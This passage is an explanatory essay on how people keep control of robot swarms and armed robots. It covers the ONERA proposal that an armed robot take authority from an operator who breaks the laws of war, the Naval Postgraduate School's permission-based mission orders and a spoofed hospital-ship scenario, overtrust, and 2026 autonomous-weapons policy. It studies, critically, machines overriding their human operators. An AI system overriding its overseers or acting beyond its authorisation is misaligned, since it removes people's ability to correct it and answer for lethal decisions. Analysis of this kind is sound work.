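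Passing control of one robot to an operator would not help much. She could drive it away from the door, but another robot would take its place. If all hundred robots asked her where to move next, she would face a hundred small questions, none of which mentioned the people inside. The robots are also unlikely to detect the problem, because each one senses only its own surroundings.

An operator can still control a swarm as a whole. Winfield and colleagues insist that people must be able to monitor a swarm and intervene if necessary. They recommend assessing the risks of the whole swarm separately from those of each robot, since robots that are individually safe can cause harm together. In the example, a camera above the shelter could detect the blocked door and alert the operator, who would then decide whether clearing debris or keeping the door free was more important. She would need commands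 that apply to every robot, such as a boundary that none may cross, because a stop command alone would leave a hundred motionless robots in front of the door.

People have to make many of the decisions before the swarm starts work. Winfield and colleagues want the swarm's designers to present the idea to a group that might include local residents, regulators and environmental organisations, which could demand limits or reject the swarm. Early consultation is especially important when nobody can easily intervene later. If doctors one day use swarms of nanorobots to deliver drugs inside the body, they may be unable to recall the robots, so the patient would have to decide before the treatment began.

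## Armed robots: dividing authority between operator and machine

Designers of rescue robots usually assume that the operator means well, even if she may be tired or overloaded, but the operator of an armed robot might aim it at a civilian. In 2012, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, researchers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the Saint-Cyr military academy, considered whether the robot should then take control. *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* treats the robot and its operator as two agents who share authority over the robot's resources. Either agent may fail, and the researchers point out that designers often neglect the human's failures.

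### A contract between two agents

In this proposal, the operator sets the goals and the robot has some freedom in how to achieve them. A contract specifies what each agent must do during the mission. It is based on the laws of war and on the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force. An agent that breaks the contract loses authority.

| Situation | Who should have authority |
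|---|---|
| The operator neglects a task, such as returning to base for fuel | The robot |
| She is too tired, stressed or distracted to carry out the mission | The robot |
| She is about to break the contract | The robot |
| Two moral or legal rules conflict | The operator, while the robot gives her information and checks that she respects the laws of war |

Each agent also monitors the other. If one notices the other aiming at a civilian and doesn't intervene, Gros and colleagues hold both equally responsible for the result. This equality is mostly nominal, because a court could try the operator and send her to prison, while engineers would only replace the robot's faulty parts or software.

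The last two rows of the table can apply to the same scene. Gros and colleagues give the example of a soldier who is ordered not to hurt civilians and to neutralise anybody armed, and then meets an armed civilian. The orders conflict, so the operator should decide. But if she aims at the man, the robot may register an attack on a civilian and take authority away from her. Her authority to decide therefore depends on how the robot classifies him, which is the question she was supposed to answer.

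### Whether the robot may overrule its operator

The best argument for letting an armed robot intervene when its operator targets civilians is that it would not override any decision the operator had a right to make. A nursing-home resident has the right to refuse to let a robot wash her, but the laws of war forbid everyone to target civilians. The robot may also be the only observer close enough to act in time, and it does not get tired or angry.

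The main argument against letting the robot block unlawful orders is that it would have to recognise them. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and both requirements call for judgement about the particular scene. If unlawful orders are rare, most of the orders that even a fairly accurate robot blocks will be lawful, much as most of the situations the firefighting robot referred to its operator would not need one. An enemy who learned what makes the robot block an order could also exploit it by making fighters look like civilians.

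Stress is a weaker reason than an unlawful order for taking control from an operator. Most people in combat are under stress, so a sensitive detector would remove authority from operators who were still making sound decisions.

It is also unclear who would answer for the robot's actions. When the operator has authority, Gros and colleagues apply vicarious liability, under which a person answers for what is done on her behalf. They offer only tentative suggestions about who is liable when the robot has authority.

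A robot that takes control from its operator could be allowed only to refuse to fire, or also to choose a different target. Gros and colleagues do not separate these powers, but the case for the first is much stronger, because refusing to fire leaves the civilian alive and gives somebody time to check, while choosing a different target is a new decision to kill. Even a refusal can lead to deaths if the person in the sights was about to attack. If the operator is exhausted, the robot could instead pass control to another officer, which would keep the decision with a person.

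Gros and colleagues were preparing an experiment with two simulated battlefields, where people throw rocks at the robot or plant explosives. The experimenters would induce the operator to behave immorally, and the robot was supposed to detect this and take authority. Because their software could not yet observe the operator, the researchers were listing in advance which actions counted as wrong. The experiment could therefore test whether the robot intervenes in response to listed actions, but not whether it can recognise unlisted wrong actions.

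### Orders that require permission

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California want people to set the ethical limits before the robot leaves. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) argues that only professional soldiers and sailors have the moral capacity, legal culpability and social authority to direct lethal force. The research, funded by the weapons manufacturer Raytheon, looks for a way to write orders that both a commander and a robot can follow.

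A planner divides the mission into goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, such as when the robot is about to break an ethical constraint. The orders specify what the robot does next in each case. A constraint may keep the robot out of an area or require it to get a person's permission before attacking.

The school learned the value of simple orders from two unmanned submarines. Phoenix, which it tested at sea in the 1990s, reasoned from general rules, and the researchers realised they could not in general prove that its missions were correct. Its successor, Aries, used simpler logic, so they could check every possible outcome. For example, a mission with five goals, three outcomes for each and no loops has at most 3⁵ = 243 routes, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

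Software then searches the orders for gaps and contradictions. According to Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, it can check whether the robot can achieve each goal and recognise an impending breach of each constraint. If the orders forbid attacks on lifeboats and the robot cannot recognise a lifeboat, the mission fails the check. The planner also runs the mission in a simulator.

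These checks depend on what people tell the software. If an engineer wrongly declares that a robot can recognise lifeboats, the orders will pass the checks. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the method assumes a robot understands its situation well enough to notice an imminent breach. Recognition is therefore as much of a problem here as in the ONERA proposal, though a mistake matters less if a person has to confirm what the robot recognises.

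### Defending a merchant ship from pirates

*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) sets out the steps of one of the school's sample missions, which sends a robot to protect a merchant ship from pirates in small boats.

| Stage | What the robot does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Follows the merchant ship from beyond the range of small arms and sends reports | Whether to escalate |
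| Identification | Photographs all nearby vessels and classes each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown | Whether the classifications are right, before anybody authorises lethal force |
| Warning | Uses a loudspeaker, lights, a siren, smoke and radio | Whether to start, since a warning may provoke the pirates |
| Escalation | Watches how the pirates respond | Whether to warn them again, fire a warning shot or stand down |
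| Attack | Shoots to disable or kill, starting with the boats that most threaten the ship | Whether to authorise lethal force, and whether to interrupt the attack |
| Low ammunition | Reports the shortage | Whether to keep some in reserve or fight to the finish |

The commander therefore makes several smaller decisions before deciding whether to kill. By then she has seen photographs of the boats and knows how the pirates reacted to a warning, which is far more information than a single request to approve an attack would give her. However, the robot has to come within range of the pirates' guns to take the photographs.

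If the pirates retreat, the robot goes back to tracking the merchant ship. It would seem to need fresh confirmation and fresh warnings before another attack, so its permission to kill ends when the danger that justified it ends. This is a better way to return control than the one in Narayanan's car, which returned control when its readings improved, without checking on the driver.

Another mission shows what can happen without a checkpoint. An enemy secretly attaches transmitters to a hospital ship in harbour to make it give off the signals of an attacking warship. In the first version, a swarm of defensive robots reacts only to the signals and attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the second, the robots first try to identify the ship and then ask a person to confirm the counterattack. She refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead.

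The scenario makes a good case for asking, but its designers scripted the refusal and did not test whether a real officer, with seconds to decide and alarms sounding, would see through the deception. By 2020, they had simulated the rescue of a sailor who had fallen overboard, but they still listed demonstrations of all the missions as necessary work. Phoenix and Aries had carried no ethical constraints at sea.

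### When communication is lost

Gros and colleagues do not discuss what the robot should do if it loses contact with its operator. Their rule for neglected tasks would be risky here, because a robot may be unable to distinguish a broken radio from an operator who has stopped paying attention. Little harm is likely if the robot takes authority to return for fuel, but if it does so to continue an attack, nobody is left to stop it.

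Lost contact is a central concern at the Naval Postgraduate School. According to its web summary, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, officers must "maintain supervisory control" of armed robots even if direct communications might be lost. They do this by specifying the robot's default behaviour in advance. In the pirate mission, a robot that cannot get the guidance it needs apparently heads for its recovery point. This avoids an unauthorised attack but leaves the merchant ship undefended. A robot watching over a lifeboat should probably stay, since it can do little harm there and its beacon may be the survivors' best chance of being found.

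Brutzman, Blais and Wu also allow a commander to authorise lethal force in advance. Suppose she confirms that three particular boats are attacking, orders the robot to stop them, and then loses contact. The robot is still carrying out her decision, although she can no longer change it. If she instead authorises attacks on any boat that behaves like a pirate's and then loses contact, the robot will decide who is a pirate. The same formal check could approve both orders, because in each case a person gave permission before the attack.

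The pirate diagram requires lethal force to be "still authorized" while the attack continues. Much depends on whether silence counts as authorisation. The orders can include time limits, so a commander could make her permission expire after five minutes unless she renewed it. A broken link would then end the attack by default. The pirates could exploit this by jamming the radio, so she would have to weigh the risk to the merchant ship against the risk of an attack she could not stop.

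### What makes human control meaningful

Both approaches keep a person involved, but that person may not have control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it means that people, not machines, decide when a weapon may use lethal force and bear the responsibility. Methnani and colleagues adopt a fuller account with two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who is aware of her responsibility and accepts it.

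An officer who approved an attack on the disguised hospital ship after seeing only the words "hostile warship" would not have meaningful control. The system would not respond to the most important moral reason against attacking, the patients on board. Investigators could trace the attack to her, but she would not have known what she was approving.

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy, their term for adjustable autonomy, can provide accountability and transparency that a human's mere presence does not. They argue that the work needed to make transfers of control possible produces both. Before engineers can build a system that transfers control, they have to specify who may transfer what to whom, when and why. Those decisions assign responsibilities in advance, so investigators can later find out who was supposed to act. The person taking over also needs to know what the machine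 has been doing and why, so engineers have to make its decisions open to inspection.

This is a good argument for designing transfers carefully, but it does not show that every transfer gives a person control. A navy could document every role and still give an officer three seconds to decide. The pirate mission comes closer to what Methnani and colleagues want, because the commander can influence events at several points.

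Their worked example, the Apple Card, is also a much easier case than a weapon. The credit card's software gave some women far lower credit limits than their husbands. Staff could not explain the decisions, and applicants had to wait six months before appealing. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues propose that a named person should be able to inspect such a decision, take control and correct it. A bank can raise a credit limit after a mistake, but nobody can reverse a missile strike, so the person overseeing a weapon has to be able to intervene before the strike.

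They would also let the system start a transfer of control when the human is unresponsive or under extreme stress. This brings their proposal close to ONERA's, but it fits badly with the original idea that people decide when a weapon may kill. Such a transfer is compatible with that idea if the machine may use its new authority only to hold fire, withdraw or find another officer.

### Speed, overtrust and nominal approval

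Critics of human control object that people are too slow. A missile detected 15 kilometres from a ship and travelling at 300 metres per second will arrive in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who has to approve each response has 5 seconds for each, even if identifying them takes no time. But pirate boats 5 kilometres away and moving at 20 metres per second take more than four minutes to arrive, which is long enough to look at a photograph and send a warning.

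The objection is therefore strong for some weapons and weak for others. A commander can authorise a missile defence in advance and limit it to a set area and period. This is easier to justify than an automatic counterattack because a missile has nobody on board, although the software may still mistake a passenger plane for one. The counterattack on the hospital ship needed a person because a mistake would kill so many people, and a delay would often be the lesser risk.

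Overtrust is harder to deal with because more time does not fix it. Methnani and colleagues note that people who trust a machine too much rarely intervene. An officer who has seen a robot classify 200 vessels correctly will be inclined to accept its next classification, and an enemy planning a deception would choose that moment. The photographs in the pirate mission help because they let the officer check the robot's classification against separate evidence. They help less if she is too busy supervising many robots to look at the photographs, and Brutzman, Blais and Wu present supervising many robots as an advantage.

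The officer's approval may then become a formality, making the officer a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for the software's decision. A log of approvals cannot show whether officers exercised real judgement. Navies could test for this by including disguised hospital ships in exercises and counting how often officers approve attacks on them. If they almost always do, requiring their approval does little to protect patients.

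### Law and policy in late 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon could comply even if its commander had made the important decisions hours earlier.

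The 2012 text also requires a weapon to stop or seek further human input before continuing if it cannot finish an attack within the time its commanders intended. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses communication, it may not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A robot that lost contact could continue its attack on the three boats its commander had chosen, but could not look for others.

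Officials and experts still disagree about which weapons such rules cover. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and called for the Pentagon to update its definitions. The definition matters because, if a weapon counts as semi-autonomous when a person approves its targets, a purely nominal approval could be enough to keep it out of the stricter category.

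The Pentagon is preparing to use such systems on a larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, the highest level of its operational structure. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

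No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

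The UN conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Activists also accused the United States of opposing stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement that most others want.

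The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement", since the countries agreed to keep working on a text. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts.
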